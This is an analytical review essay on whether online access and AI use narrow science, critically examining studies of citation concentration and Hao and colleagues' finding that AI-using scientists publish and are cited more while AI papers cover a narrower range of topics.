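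JSTOR articles may also have gained at the expense of others. McCabe and Snyder describe a 2009 study by Depken and Ward, who found that authors at institutions with access to more JSTOR journals cited those journals more and other journals less. An analysis limited to JSTOR volumes would miss this kind of narrowing. McCabe and Snyder think the study overstates the effect, though, because the number of journals an author can reach through JSTOR partly determines how many citations count as citations to JSTOR journals.

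The effect of JSTOR subscriptions on citations was on average more than twice as large for authors outside the Western countries as for authors in the United States. Non-Western authors made only 6 percent of the citations that McCabe and Snyder could sort by country, so their gains hardly change the totals, but online access did bring more of the literature within their reach.

### Free access

Online access and free access are different, although people often discuss them together. An online article may still require a subscription, whereas an open-access article is free to read. Studies of open access can show whether price keeps researchers from citing work that is already online, but not what happened when researchers stopped leafing through printed journals and began to search.

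Early studies reported large citation gains from free access. In 2004, Stevan Harnad, a prominent advocate of open access, and Tim Brody found that physics articles their authors had posted online received 298 percent more citations than others. However, authors may choose to post their best work, and this selection effect could produce a gap even if free access did not increase citations.

Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, removed this problem by assigning access at random. In early 2007, with the permission of the American Physiological Society, they made 247 articles in 11 of its journals free as soon as they appeared online. The other 1,372 articles were also online from the start, but readers needed a subscription for the first year. Over six months, the free articles had 89 percent more full-text downloads, 42 percent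 more PDF downloads and 23 percent more visitors.

The extra readers did not lead to extra citations. Nine to twelve months after publication, researchers had cited 59 percent of the free articles and 63 percent of the others. Adjusted for differences such as article length and journal, the estimated effect of free access was 5 percent fewer citations, with a range of uncertainty from 19 percent fewer to 10 percent more. Davis and colleagues suggested that most of the extra readers were outside the research community that cites papers, since researchers at well-funded institutions already had subscriptions.

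The trial was too short to detect citations that build up over years, and the team had planned it to detect gains of about 20 percent or more. A longer test would have been difficult because the society makes all its articles free after a year. The trial also measured whether free articles are cited more than their neighbours, not whether citations become more concentrated. If every article became free at once, none would have an advantage, but readers might still converge on the same few papers. The result therefore doesn't contradict what Evans found about free access.

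### Scientists and countries instead of papers

*Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) measured citations per scientist instead of per paper, using data on 4 million authors and 26 million papers, and found rising inequality. The most cited 1 percent of scientists held 14 percent of all citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.70. The data cover 118 disciplines in the natural and medical sciences, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*.

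This is compatible with the falling concentration among papers. Suppose four scientists each write one paper alone and every paper gets ten citations. Each scientist has 25 percent of the citations. If one of them also co-authors the other three papers, and every author gets full credit, she has 40 of the 70 citations credited to the four, or 57 percent. Citations are still spread equally over the papers, and later authors read and cite the same work.

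Rising inequality among scientists may therefore come from changes in who writes papers with whom. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the pair suggests several possible causes, not including online access: larger teams, collaboration between disciplines, big data and better computing methods. He says it would take more research to establish the link.

Countries show a similar pattern. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, compared citations between countries with the similarity of their abstracts in nearly 20 million papers from 150 fields. Over almost 35 years, the leading countries increasingly received more citations than others doing similar research, which is hard to explain by subject alone. The growing output of Europe and Asia reduced the number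 of uncited papers, but attention is still unequally divided between countries.

### How much of the 2008 claim survives

Later studies give the least support to Evans's claim that online access makes researchers cite newer work. Across science, citations have moved towards older articles, and the one study that tracked individual volumes found that JSTOR usually increased citations to the oldest articles most. His estimate could still hold for journals outside economics and business, relative to the citations they would have received in print, but none of these studies has confirmed it.

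The share of papers with at least one citation has risen in the raw counts and stayed mostly flat after correction for growth, so the claim that researchers cite fewer different articles does not hold on this measure. In economics and business, JSTOR increased this share. Evans reported the strongest effects in the life sciences, and no study with volume-level controls and a measure of concentration has yet tested them.

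His claim about concentration has the most support, but only for papers cited at least once. In the count from reference lists, the Gini coefficient for these papers rose somewhat over four decades. The corrected Herfindahl-Hirschman index has also risen in health since 2007, and there are signs of growing concentration at the top in mathematics and computer science. These increases are small, and the studies that found them didn't record which journals were online, so they can't show that online access was the cause.

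## AI-using scientists: more papers, more citations

Evans returned to the question of narrowing with Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing, this time studying AI and also its effect on the careers of scientists who use it. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave first results from 67.9 million papers, and the final version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The team found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations, while AI papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics.

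The final version covers 41.3 million English-language journal and conference papers from OpenAlex, published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team left out computer science and mathematics because many papers in those fields develop AI methods, and the study was about scientists who apply AI in other fields.

### How the team identified AI papers

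Hao and colleagues call a natural-science paper "AI-augmented" if a classifier identifies it, from its title and abstract, as using AI methods. They built the classifier from BERT, a language model that researchers often retrain to sort texts. They first trained it on 26,165 papers from eight specialist AI journals and conferences, as examples of AI research, and 291,035 randomly chosen papers, as examples of conventional research. They then ran it on all of OpenAlex to find other journals and conferences that published mostly AI papers, and trained it again with papers from these added. One copy of the model scores titles, another scores abstracts, and the classifier averages the two scores.

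It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. The most common methods in these papers include neural networks for analysing images and principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for summarising many variables in a few. Language models appear among the common methods only in the last few years, and only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later. The results therefore mostly concern older kinds of machine learning.

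To check the classifier, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each one. The experts agreed almost perfectly, and the classifier achieved an F1-score of 0.875 against their labels, where a perfect score is 1. The F1-score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (the share of flagged papers that use AI) and *R* is recall (the share of AI papers that the classifier flags).

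An F1-score depends on how common AI papers are in the test sample. Hao and colleagues describe their sample of 1,320 papers as random. If 0.75 percent of papers use AI, a random sample of that size would contain only about ten AI papers, but their detailed results imply far more. For example, the classifier had an F1-score of 0.978 on 60 medical papers from before 2015, which is possible only if at least 22 of them used AI.

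A classifier can do well on a balanced sample and still make many mistakes across the whole database. If it wrongly flagged one conventional paper in 400, it would make one or two such errors in a sample of 660 AI papers and 660 conventional ones. Across 41 million papers, it would make about 100,000, a third of all the papers it flagged. We therefore can't tell from the F1-score how many of the 310,957 flagged papers really use AI. The team gives one example of a wrongly flagged paper, a geology article from 2006. The classifier had given weight to the words "representing" and "deep", but "deep" referred to deep uncertainty, not deep learning.

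The classifier also misses any use of AI that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract, a limit Hao and colleagues acknowledge. A biologist might use an AI program to count cells and mention it only in the methods section, or draft a paper with a chatbot and not mention it at all. Such scientists end up in the comparison group, so if AI helps people publish more, the study will understate the difference.

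### Differences in output, citations and careers

Hao and colleagues count an author as an AI adopter if at least one of their papers is flagged. They state this rule for the 2.3 million careers they followed in detail. They presumably also used it for the 5.4 million researchers in their main comparison, since they don't give a different rule there.

Adopters published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other researchers and received 4.84 times as many citations. The direction of these differences was the same in every field and also in papers that appear in Web of Science. Their size changed a great deal between the two versions of the study:

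| | 2024 version | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Share flagged as AI | 1.57% | 0.75% |
| Adopters' papers per year, relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| Adopters' citations per year, relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| How much sooner adopters led a project | about 4 years | 1.37 years |

The classifier's F1-score was almost the same in both versions, so it doesn't reflect these changes. The estimates depend on which papers the team included.

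Most of the citation gap comes from the number of papers. Adopters publish 3.02 times as many papers as non-adopters, so they would receive about three times as many citations even if their papers were cited no more often. They receive 4.84 times as many, or roughly 1.6 times as many per paper.

On average, AI papers received 98.7 percent more citations per year than other papers, and the gap persisted when the team excluded reviews and editorials. AI papers also appeared more often in the most cited journals, which could explain part of the difference.

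Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a similar result with a different classifier. They analysed more than a million OpenAlex papers, dropping those that discuss AI without using it, and scored them on measures that combine citations with novelty, such as an unusual mix of earlier work or new phrases. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top 10 percent. Ding and colleagues included papers that develop new AI methods, which Hao and colleagues tried to avoid, so the two studies don't cover quite the same group. Both compare papers that differ in many ways besides the use of AI.

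Hao and colleagues treated the last author of a paper as the project leader, as is usual in the natural sciences. They called scientists "junior" until they first appeared as last author and "established" after that. They modelled the wait to become established as an exponential distribution, in which a junior scientist has the same chance of becoming a leader each year. The estimated yearly rate, λ, was 0.158 for AI adopters and 0.130 for others. The expected wait among those who take more than a year is 1/λ + 1, or about 7.3 years for adopters and 8.7 for others.

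Some of this difference may come from how the team chose the careers. They excluded scientists who were still publishing after 2022, because it was unclear how their careers would end. AI papers are much more common in recent years, so many adopters must have started recently. A recent starter who had stopped publishing by 2022 can't have waited 20 years to lead a project, while a non-adopter who started in the 1980s could have. This would make adopters look faster even if AI made no difference.

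Adopters were also more likely to ever become leaders. Their probability was 45 percent, about 5 percentage points (13.64 percent) higher than that of non-adopters. The evidence within single fields is weak, though, because Hao and colleagues report P-values below 0.2 in four of the six fields, while the usual threshold is 0.05.

AI papers had an average of 5.57 authors, compared with 6.90 for other papers. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per AI paper and 2.89 per other paper, while established scientists averaged 3.58 and 4.01. AI may be doing work that junior scientists used to do. But a project that analyses existing data may also need fewer people than one that runs laboratory experiments, with or without AI. The study compares different teams, not the same teams before and after they took up AI, so it can't be used to separate these explanations.

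Smaller teams could also explain some of the earlier leadership. Each paper has one last author, so if that position were assigned at random, each author would have an 18 percent chance of getting it in the average AI team and a 14 percent chance in the average conventional team. Scientists in smaller teams would become "established" sooner by this definition without gaining any more independence or responsibility.

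Adopters were less likely to stop publishing, but this difference was much smaller for researchers in Africa and South America than for those in North America and the Asia-Pacific region. It was also smaller for women than for men, and much smaller for Black researchers than for white ones, according to the team's estimates of gender and ethnicity from authors' names. AI may help scientists more when they have good equipment, data and colleagues. Adopters in richer places may also have had better prospects to begin with.

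### Why prolific authors are more likely to count as adopters

A scientist with even one flagged paper counts as an adopter. People who write more papers have more chances to have one flagged, so this rule can produce a large gap in output between adopters and others even if AI has no effect on anyone.

If every paper has the same chance *p* of being flagged as an AI paper, whoever writes it, then an author of *n* papers has at least one flagged, and so counts as an adopter, with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.75 percent, as in the whole dataset, this probability is 7 percent for an author of 10 papers and 53 percent for an author of 100.

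For example, in a group of 1,000 scientists with careers of the same length, 900 might write 10 papers each and 100 might write 100 each. The formula gives about 65 adopters among the 900 and 53 among the 100. These 118 adopters average 50 papers each, while the other 882 scientists average 15. Adopters appear to be 3.4 times as productive, although AI did not increase their output.

This example illustrates the bias but doesn't estimate how much of the real gap is due to counting. The ratio depends on the invented mix of scientists, and real AI papers are not spread at random. Some scientists specialise in AI and write many such papers, while others would never write one. The more AI papers cluster among specialists, the weaker the bias, because a scientist's second AI paper doesn't create another adopter. If some scientists wrote only AI papers and the rest wrote none, the number of papers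 a person wrote wouldn't affect their chance of being an adopter.

Co-authorship could strengthen the bias. When the classifier flags a paper with six authors, all six count as adopters, including one who only supplied tissue samples. A senior scientist who puts their name on every paper from a large laboratory is therefore likely to count as an adopter even if they have never used AI.

Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison among researchers who had published every year for at least five years. The gap narrowed, with AI adopters having 2.40 times as many papers and 3.88 times as many citations. Among those who had published every year for at least ten years, it was 2.41 times for papers and 4.31 times for citations. These restrictions exclude people who published briefly and left science, but they don't fix the counting problem. Someone who wrote one paper a year for ten years and someone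 who wrote ten a year over the same period would both be in the second group, and the more prolific one would still be more likely to count as an adopter.

Comparing scientists by the share of their papers that use AI, instead of by whether they have any, would reduce the bias. A prolific author has more chances to write at least one AI paper, but doesn't have a higher expected share of AI papers.

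### Comparing scientists with similar early careers

Scientists who take up AI may also have been more successful before they did so. Hao and colleagues tested this in the study's supplement by matching 11,019 scientists who published their first AI paper in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never published one but had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years. By the tenth year, the adopters were receiving 24.45 percent more citations a year.

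In a separate comparison, Hao and colleagues matched scientists on the number of papers they had published early on. By year ten, those who had adopted AI were publishing 9.61 percent more papers a year than those who had not. They found the same pattern for 9,837 scientists who took up AI in their fifth year.

These gaps are far smaller than the main ones, which are 384 percent more citations (4.84 times as many) and 202 percent more papers (3.02 times as many). Matching removes much of the difference that existed before anyone used AI. A scientist who published little and soon left counts fully in the main comparison, but can't be matched with an adopter whose early career was much stronger. Matching also reduces the counting problem, because the matched adopters and non-adopters had similar records when the adopters published their first AI paper.

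The main and matched comparisons cover different scientists, so it would be wrong to conclude that the rest of the main gap, more than 90 percent of it, comes from selection. The main comparison covers scientists of all ages and career stages, while the matched one looks at a single year for people who took up AI early. Someone who started using AI after 20 years might gain more or less from it. The main group also includes scientists with many AI papers, while a scientist in the matched group may have published one in year three and never used AI again. If the advantage grows with time or use, the result for year ten would miss some of it.

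The matched comparison also has problems. Most researchers in the study are not adopters, yet only 1,926 of them were matched with 11,019 adopters, and the supplement doesn't explain why so few were. It also describes matching only on early citations or early papers, not on field, country, institution or the year a scientist started. Reference lists have grown longer since the 1980s, and AI use has become more common. If the adopters started later than their matches, they would receive more citations for that reason alone.

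The comparison also uses information from after the match. The comparison group includes only scientists who never published an AI paper, even in later years. Scientists who go on to write many papers are more likely to write at least one AI paper and be excluded, so the group is skewed toward less productive scientists.

Even a small chance of this could matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the possible matches write 10 papers after their third year and half write 40, and that each paper has a 0.75 percent chance of using AI. About 7 percent of the first half and 26 percent of the second would publish an AI paper and drop out of the comparison group. The average for those who remain would fall from 25 papers to 23.3. Adopters who also averaged 25 would then appear to publish 7 percent more, not far from the 9.61 percent that Hao and colleagues found. The real effect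 could be smaller or larger. A fairer comparison would match each adopter with scientists who had not used AI by year three, and keep those scientists in the group if they took it up later.

Hao and colleagues take the matched results as evidence that AI itself contributes to scientists' success, but they say they can't fully establish cause. The results are consistent with a modest benefit, but also with little or no benefit if early adopters worked in better-funded laboratories or in fields where citations were growing faster.

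## Narrower topics in AI-using research: measurement and limits

Scientists who use AI may do well individually while their papers, as a group, cover a narrower range of topics. To test this, Hao and colleagues compared how widely AI papers and other papers in the same discipline spread across topics. They found a 4.63% gap between the two groups, but in their abstract they describe it as a change in science itself, writing that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". Most of the doubts about the figure concern what the gap means.

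### Knowledge extent

The team gave each paper a position in a space of 768 dimensions using SPECTER 2.0, an embedding model whose developers trained it on scientific papers and adjusted it using the citations between them. They then found the centre *c* of each sample, which is the average position of its *n* papers:

*c* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The knowledge extent is the straight-line distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

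*KE* = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖, for *i* from 1 to *n*

Hao and colleagues call this distance from the centre the "diameter" of the space the papers cover, although it is closer to a radius.

Because there are more than 130 conventional papers for every AI paper, the team compared samples of equal size. In each discipline, they randomly picked 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 conventional papers, calculated the knowledge extent of each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63 percent lower for the AI samples than for the conventional ones, and it was lower in all six disciplines.

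Many AI samples still covered a wider range of topics than many conventional ones. The team used a median test, which finds the joint median of the two groups and checks whether one group falls below it more often. The smallest chi-squared value in any discipline was 84.05. With 1,000 samples in each group, this means about 60 percent of the conventional samples were above the joint median, compared with 40 percent of the AI samples. The P-value is still below 0.001 because there are so many samples. But they all come from the same papers, so drawing more would lower the P-value without adding evidence.

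Knowledge extent is a length, so the gap of 4.63 percent shows that AI papers reach less far from their centre, but not that they cover 4.63 percent fewer topics. Reducing the radius by 4.63 percent cuts the area of a circle by 9 percent and the volume of a sphere by 13 percent. In 768 dimensions, the same reduction removes almost all of the volume, so the loss of volume isn't a sensible measure of lost topics either.

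Hao and colleagues also divided the disciplines into more than 200 sub-fields, and AI papers had the smaller knowledge extent in more than 70 percent of them. If the two groups did not differ, AI papers would have the smaller extent in about half of the sub-fields by chance. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary of the study from Evans's university, the University of Chicago, describes the 70 percent as "the vast majority". The results for single sub-fields are probably less reliable than those for whole disciplines. The supplement counts 252 sub-fields, which leaves an average of only about 1,200 AI papers in each. If the team still drew 1,000 papers at a time, the samples from a typical sub-field shared most of their papers, and the same distant article would have repeatedly determined the result.

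The team also compared the entropy of the two groups, which measures how evenly papers are distributed. If 100 papers fall equally into four topics, the entropy is 2 bits. If 70 of them are on one topic and the other three topics have 10 each, it is 1.36 bits. AI papers had lower entropy than conventional papers in all six disciplines, so they cluster more. Unlike knowledge extent, entropy doesn't depend on a single paper, and it also indicates that AI research is narrower.

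### Work that cites AI papers

Hao and colleagues then studied the papers that cite AI papers. They grouped each paper with the papers that cite it, which they call a "paper family", and measured the distance from the original paper to the farthest citing paper. They added the citing papers one at a time in order of publication so that they could compare families of the same size.

The families of AI papers, which include the research that builds on them, reached 3.46 percent further on average than those of conventional papers. The difference was significant at the loose threshold of P ≤ 0.1 in 30 of 32 comparisons. Hao and colleagues conclude that the smaller extent of AI papers as a group doesn't come from each paper leading to a narrower range of later work.

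We would expect this if many AI papers supply tools. A program that counts cells in microscope images could be useful to cancer researchers, botanists and people who study soil bacteria. The paper introducing the program would be close to other papers about image analysis, but the papers citing it would be far apart. A cluster of similar AI papers could therefore help scientists study more topics, even though the cluster is narrow.

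The team found another difference in follow-on engagement, which is the share of possible citations among the papers citing one work that are actually made. Suppose ten papers cite the same work. The second could have cited the first, the third could have cited the first two, and so on, for a total of 45 possible citations. If *n* papers cite the work and there are *k* citations among them, follow-on engagement is:

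*EG* = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

With nine citations among the ten papers, engagement is 9 out of 45, or 20 percent. With seven, it is 15.6 percent, or 22 percent lower. Hao and colleagues report a gap of about this size, with engagement 22 percent lower among papers citing AI work than among papers citing conventional work.

They describe the result as a star, in which many papers cite one popular work but not each other, and call such groups "lonely crowds". They think emerging fields look different, because researchers in them respond to one another. The low engagement could also arise because paper families spread across many fields. A botanist and a cancer researcher who use the same cell-counting program have little reason to cite each other, so the lack of citations between them doesn't show that either is isolated.

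Engagement also depends on how many citations a work receives. Suppose each paper citing a work also cites, on average, one of the other papers citing it. Ten such papers produce 10 of a possible 45 citations among themselves, or 22 percent, while twenty produce 20 of a possible 190, or 11 percent. Engagement falls by half with no change in citing behavior. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, so their engagement would be lower for this reason alone. The gap is hard to interpret unless the team compared works with equal numbers of citations, which their description of the measure doesn't mention.

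Timing could have a similar effect. AI papers have become much more common in recent years, so many of the papers that cite them must be recent too. Two papers published within a few months of each other usually can't cite each other, but the formula counts a citation between them as possible.

Hao and colleagues also mention earlier research that found more engagement around works whose meaning was ambiguous. Scientists may discuss an ambiguous paper with one another because they disagree about what it implies. Lower engagement around AI papers may therefore partly reflect clarity about how to use them.

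### Duplicated work and unequal citations

Hao and colleagues sampled 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier paper to find out whether scientists who don't cite each other do the same work. In 9 percent of the pairs, one of the two papers also cited the other. The median distance between the papers was 18 percent larger in pairs without such a citation, which suggests that most of these pairs are about different subjects. But the closest pairs without a citation were 77 percent closer together than the closest pairs with one. They take this to mean that some scientists duplicate one another's work without knowing it.

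The evidence for duplication is weaker than it looks. There were about ten times as many pairs without a citation as with one, and the larger group is likely to contain more very similar pairs simply because of its size. Some of these pairs might also be two records of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article based on it. The sample also covers all papers, not only those that cite AI work. It could show that papers that don't cite each other sometimes overlap, but concluding that AI research has more duplication depends on the engagement gap.

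Citations are also more concentrated among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for conventional papers. The top 22 percent of AI papers received 80 percent of the citations, and the top 54 percent received 95 percent. The 22 percent figure isn't historically unusual. Larivière and colleagues found that 23 percent of natural-science papers from 1990 received 80 percent of the citations, although they counted citations over a much shorter period.

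Simulations by Kim and colleagues showed that more citations usually lower the Gini coefficient. AI papers receive more citations than others, so this effect can't explain why their coefficient is higher. The papers' ages might explain some of the difference. The number of AI papers has grown so quickly that a random group contains many that have had little time to collect citations and a few that have had decades. A higher coefficient also doesn't show that scientists study fewer topics, since one widely used method can attract citations from many fields.

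### Data-rich topics

Hao and colleagues think AI papers cluster because AI works best where there is plenty of data. To test this, they sorted papers into 1,883 topics and compared the share of AI papers in each topic with several possible causes. The share had almost no correlation with how often scientists cited the topic's conventional papers, or with how likely its AI papers were to be funded (below 0.1 in all cases, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

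For data, the team counted how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appeared in the titles and abstracts of a topic's papers. The correlation with the share of AI papers was 0.24 for 1980 to 2014, when older machine learning was the main form of AI, 0.36 for 2015 to 2022, the period of deep learning, and 0.43 from 2023 onwards. These correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that the data words account for 6, 13 and 18 percent of the variation between topics in the three periods.

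*The Thrill of Surprise* calls this mechanism "straightforward". The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* goes further and describes scientists who use AI as migrating towards areas with abundant data. But the analysis compares topics and doesn't follow individual scientists between them. The same correlations would appear if no scientist had changed topics and those in data-rich topics had found AI more useful.

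Counting words also measures a topic's data only indirectly. An abstract that contains the phrase "few data exist" raises a topic's score as much as one that announces a new dataset. More importantly, AI papers may raise the score because their abstracts usually mention the data used. Suppose that, in every topic, 20 percent of conventional abstracts and 60 percent of AI abstracts contain one of these words. A topic with no AI papers would score 20 percent, while a topic where a tenth of papers use AI would score 24 percent, even if both had the same amount of data.

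AI papers are too rare in most topics for this bias to matter much, but the topics where they are common strongly influence the correlation. The bias would also grow as AI spreads, so it might account for part of the rise from 0.24 to 0.43. The team could have avoided it by counting the words only in conventional papers. They restricted their measures of a topic's citations to conventional papers, but they don't describe doing the same for data.

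The results also show that the data explanation is incomplete. The team divided the topics into ten tiers by data score and compared AI and conventional papers within each tier. AI papers had the smaller knowledge extent in every tier, even where data words were rarest. If AI papers covered less ground only because they favoured data-rich topics, the gap should have mostly disappeared within tiers.

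One possible reason it didn't is that each tier contains about 190 topics, so AI papers could still be concentrated on a few topics within every tier. Another is that AI papers might look alike because they describe similar methods, whatever their topic.

### Science as a whole

Even if AI papers cover a narrower range of topics, that doesn't show that AI has narrowed science. Hao and colleagues compared two groups of papers and did not report how the knowledge extent of any discipline changed from year to year.

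AI papers are unlikely to have a large effect on science as a whole because they make up only 0.75 percent of the total. A random sample of 1,000 natural-science papers contains seven or eight of them. If these were replaced with conventional papers from the same discipline, the sample's typical knowledge extent would hardly change, because it depends mainly on the farthest paper, which would be an AI paper in fewer than one in 100 samples.

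This calculation covers the whole period from 1980 to 2025, and AI papers are now much more common than their average over that period. Their share grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology. AI could also narrow the range of topics in conventional papers, for example if scientists who don't use it follow colleagues into popular topics. Comparing AI papers with conventional ones would miss this effect, because both groups would narrow.

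Some later accounts describe the gap as a trend. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI's effects on research and innovation, cites the study as showing that the range of topics "has narrowed by 4.63%". Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that AI work shrinks the range of topics by almost 5 percent. It also gives the sample as 10,000 papers, but the team used that number to draw an illustration, not to calculate the result. The political scientist Henry Farrell's essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* says AI-enabled research tends to shrink scientific inquiry to fewer questions. Hao and colleagues' abstract invites these readings, but the main text reports more cautiously that AI research "is associated with" a smaller knowledge extent.

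*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) comes closer to measuring change. It uses the same family of embeddings but measures the average distance of a field's papers from their centre, not the greatest distance, and tracks its growth from year to year. In medicine, language models appear to have widened the field at first and narrowed it later. If so, a single comparison across the whole period could hide these opposite effects.

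Studies of particular tools can also reach different results. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The study found that after AlphaFold2's release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with known structures.

### Shared methods and stray papers

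An embedding reflects everything in a title and abstract, including the method. Two papers that use neural networks, one on tumours and one on earthquakes, share words that two conventional papers on the same subjects might not. AI papers could therefore lie closer together than conventional papers even if both groups covered the same subjects.

A small effect of this kind could produce the gap. Suppose the farthest paper in each group is 10 units from its group's centre in subject matter. The conventional paper is also 3 units away in method, while the AI paper is 0 units away because all AI papers use similar methods. If the two differences are at right angles, the conventional paper is √(10² + 3²) = 10.44 units from its group's centre, and the AI paper is 10 units from its group's centre. The AI group's knowledge extent is then 4.2 percent smaller, close to the reported 4.63 percent, even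 though its subjects are just as varied.

This example exaggerates how alike the AI papers are, since methods as different as principal component analysis and language models don't share a vocabulary. But the classifier learned from papers in AI journals and conferences, so it probably selected papers with similar wording.

A useful test would compare AI papers with conventional papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy. If the conventional papers also had a smaller knowledge extent than a random sample, the gap would have little to do with AI in particular. Hao and colleagues used such a group, papers with "nano" in the title, to compare citations, but they don't report its knowledge extent.

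The way the team formed the two groups may also have made stray papers, which can set the greatest distance, more common in the conventional group. A paper had to resemble AI research to get into the AI group, whereas the conventional group contains everything else, including papers that OpenAlex has put in the wrong discipline. Suppose 1 in 200 conventional papers is misfiled, but only 1 in 5,000 AI papers. A sample of 1,000 conventional papers would contain at least one misfiled paper 99 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for an AI sample of the same size. Taking the median of many samples can't correct for this, because nearly every conventional sample would contain a misfiled paper.

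Errors in the AI group could have the opposite effect. The classifier mistakenly flagged the geology article about deep uncertainty, which would have made the AI papers look more varied. Neither kind of error is likely to explain the lower entropy, because a few misclassified papers barely affect how evenly the rest are distributed.

Differences in publication date could also have skewed the comparison. A random sample of conventional papers from 1980 to 2025 includes subjects that scientists have since abandoned, while AI papers come mostly from recent years. AI papers would therefore cover fewer subjects even if they were as varied as other papers published at the same time.

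### Robustness checks

Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, and AI papers had the smaller knowledge extent each time. Each check answers a particular objection:

| Check | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance (the angle between embeddings) instead of straight-line distance | The gap depends on one way of calculating distance |
| 135 dimensions instead of 768, keeping 90% of the variation | Small, meaningless differences across many dimensions produce the gap |
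| Only the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science | Minor journals or poor records in OpenAlex produce the gap |
| Only the 4.8 million papers from 2023 onwards | AI papers look narrower because they are more recent, or the result applies only to older kinds of AI |

The check on recent papers is the most informative because it removes most of the age difference between the two groups. The supplement describes the results as consistent with those for earlier decades, though possibly less significant because there are fewer papers. This doesn't support the claim in *The Thrill of Surprise* that the pattern "persists and increases" with each wave of AI. The increase reported in the supplement is in the correlation between AI use and data words.

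The check against Web of Science should also remove some misfiled or low-quality records, including some of the stray papers. Some stray papers remain because papers keep the disciplines OpenAlex gave them.

None of these checks deals with shared methods. Changing the distance formula or reducing the number of dimensions leaves the embedding model the same, so any closeness that comes from shared vocabulary remains. The team also compared distances in fewer dimensions with the original ones for 3,000 pairs of papers and found correlations above 0.95. The simplified space therefore preserves the distances between ordinary pairs, but this doesn't show that the original distances reflect subject matter alone.

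They also used only one embedding model. Su and colleagues found that a measure of diversity can rank collections well with one model and poorly with another. Repeating the analysis with a different model would be worthwhile, particularly one not trained on citations. Papers about neural networks tend to cite the same earlier work, so a model trained on citations may place them closer together.

### Topic labels instead of distances

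*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined how works were distributed across the topic labels that OpenAlex attaches to them, instead of using distances. It covered 227 million OpenAlex works from 1960 to 2024, including books and dissertations, in 46 fields from the sciences to the humanities.

They also identified AI research differently from Hao and colleagues. A language model picked out the sentences in each abstract that described the method, then listed the methods and classified each as AI or not. This was meant to separate works that use AI from works that only discuss it. The team checked the model's classifications against human judgements of 911 abstracts.

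They also found that, in most fields, the share of works in the top five topics was about 20 percentage points higher for AI works than for other works, and that AI works had lower entropy. The gap in shares doesn't depend on outliers, since one stray paper can't change a topic's share by much. Works that used statistical methods other than AI showed no such gap, which counts against the objection that any group of papers with a common method will look narrow.

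But topic labels may describe methods as well as subjects. Castro-Torres and colleagues report that AI research is confined to a few topics with strong links to computer science. In Hao and colleagues' data, one of the most prominent labels among medical AI papers is "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition". If papers on tumours, eye disease and broken bones all get a label like this, they will seem to share a topic when they share only a technique. Common statistical methods such as regression may have no equivalent label, which could be why works using them were no more concentrated than others.

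Castro-Torres and colleagues also describe earlier research that reached a similar result with embeddings. The researchers searched for papers containing AI-related words and found that these were more alike than papers without such words. The problem of shared vocabulary is especially clear here, because the search itself selected papers with words in common.

New evidence on novelty is also inconclusive. Ding and colleagues found that almost 22 percent of AI papers ranked in the top 10 percent for unusual combinations of earlier work, compared with under 10 percent of other papers. The share was highest, at 27 percent, for papers that used AI as a tool. But papers that didn't use AI were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase.

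This is compatible with AI papers covering fewer topics. A biologist who uses a neural network will probably cite computer science alongside biology, which counts as an unusual combination. If a thousand biologists do this in the same few areas, each paper may score well for novelty while the papers as a group cover a narrow range of topics. The result for new phrases fits the narrowing claim better, but the difference is small. Papers that adapted AI methods or developed new ones were also more likely than conventional papers to introduce a new phrase.

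### Whether a narrower range matters

Hao and colleagues compared the knowledge extent (range of topics) of 252 sub-fields with the average number of citations their papers received and with the papers' disruption scores. A paper's disruption score is higher when later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. The correlations were below 0.1 in almost all cases, so a sub-field's range of topics had little relation to how often its papers were cited or how disruptive they were.

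The team concludes that topic diversity does no harm and probably gives scientists more to explore. The same result also means that narrow sub-fields produced no fewer disruptive papers, though we might expect them to if a smaller knowledge extent held back progress. But comparing sub-fields can't show what would happen if one of them became narrower over time. Citations also measure other scientists' attention to existing work, so they miss research that nobody has done.

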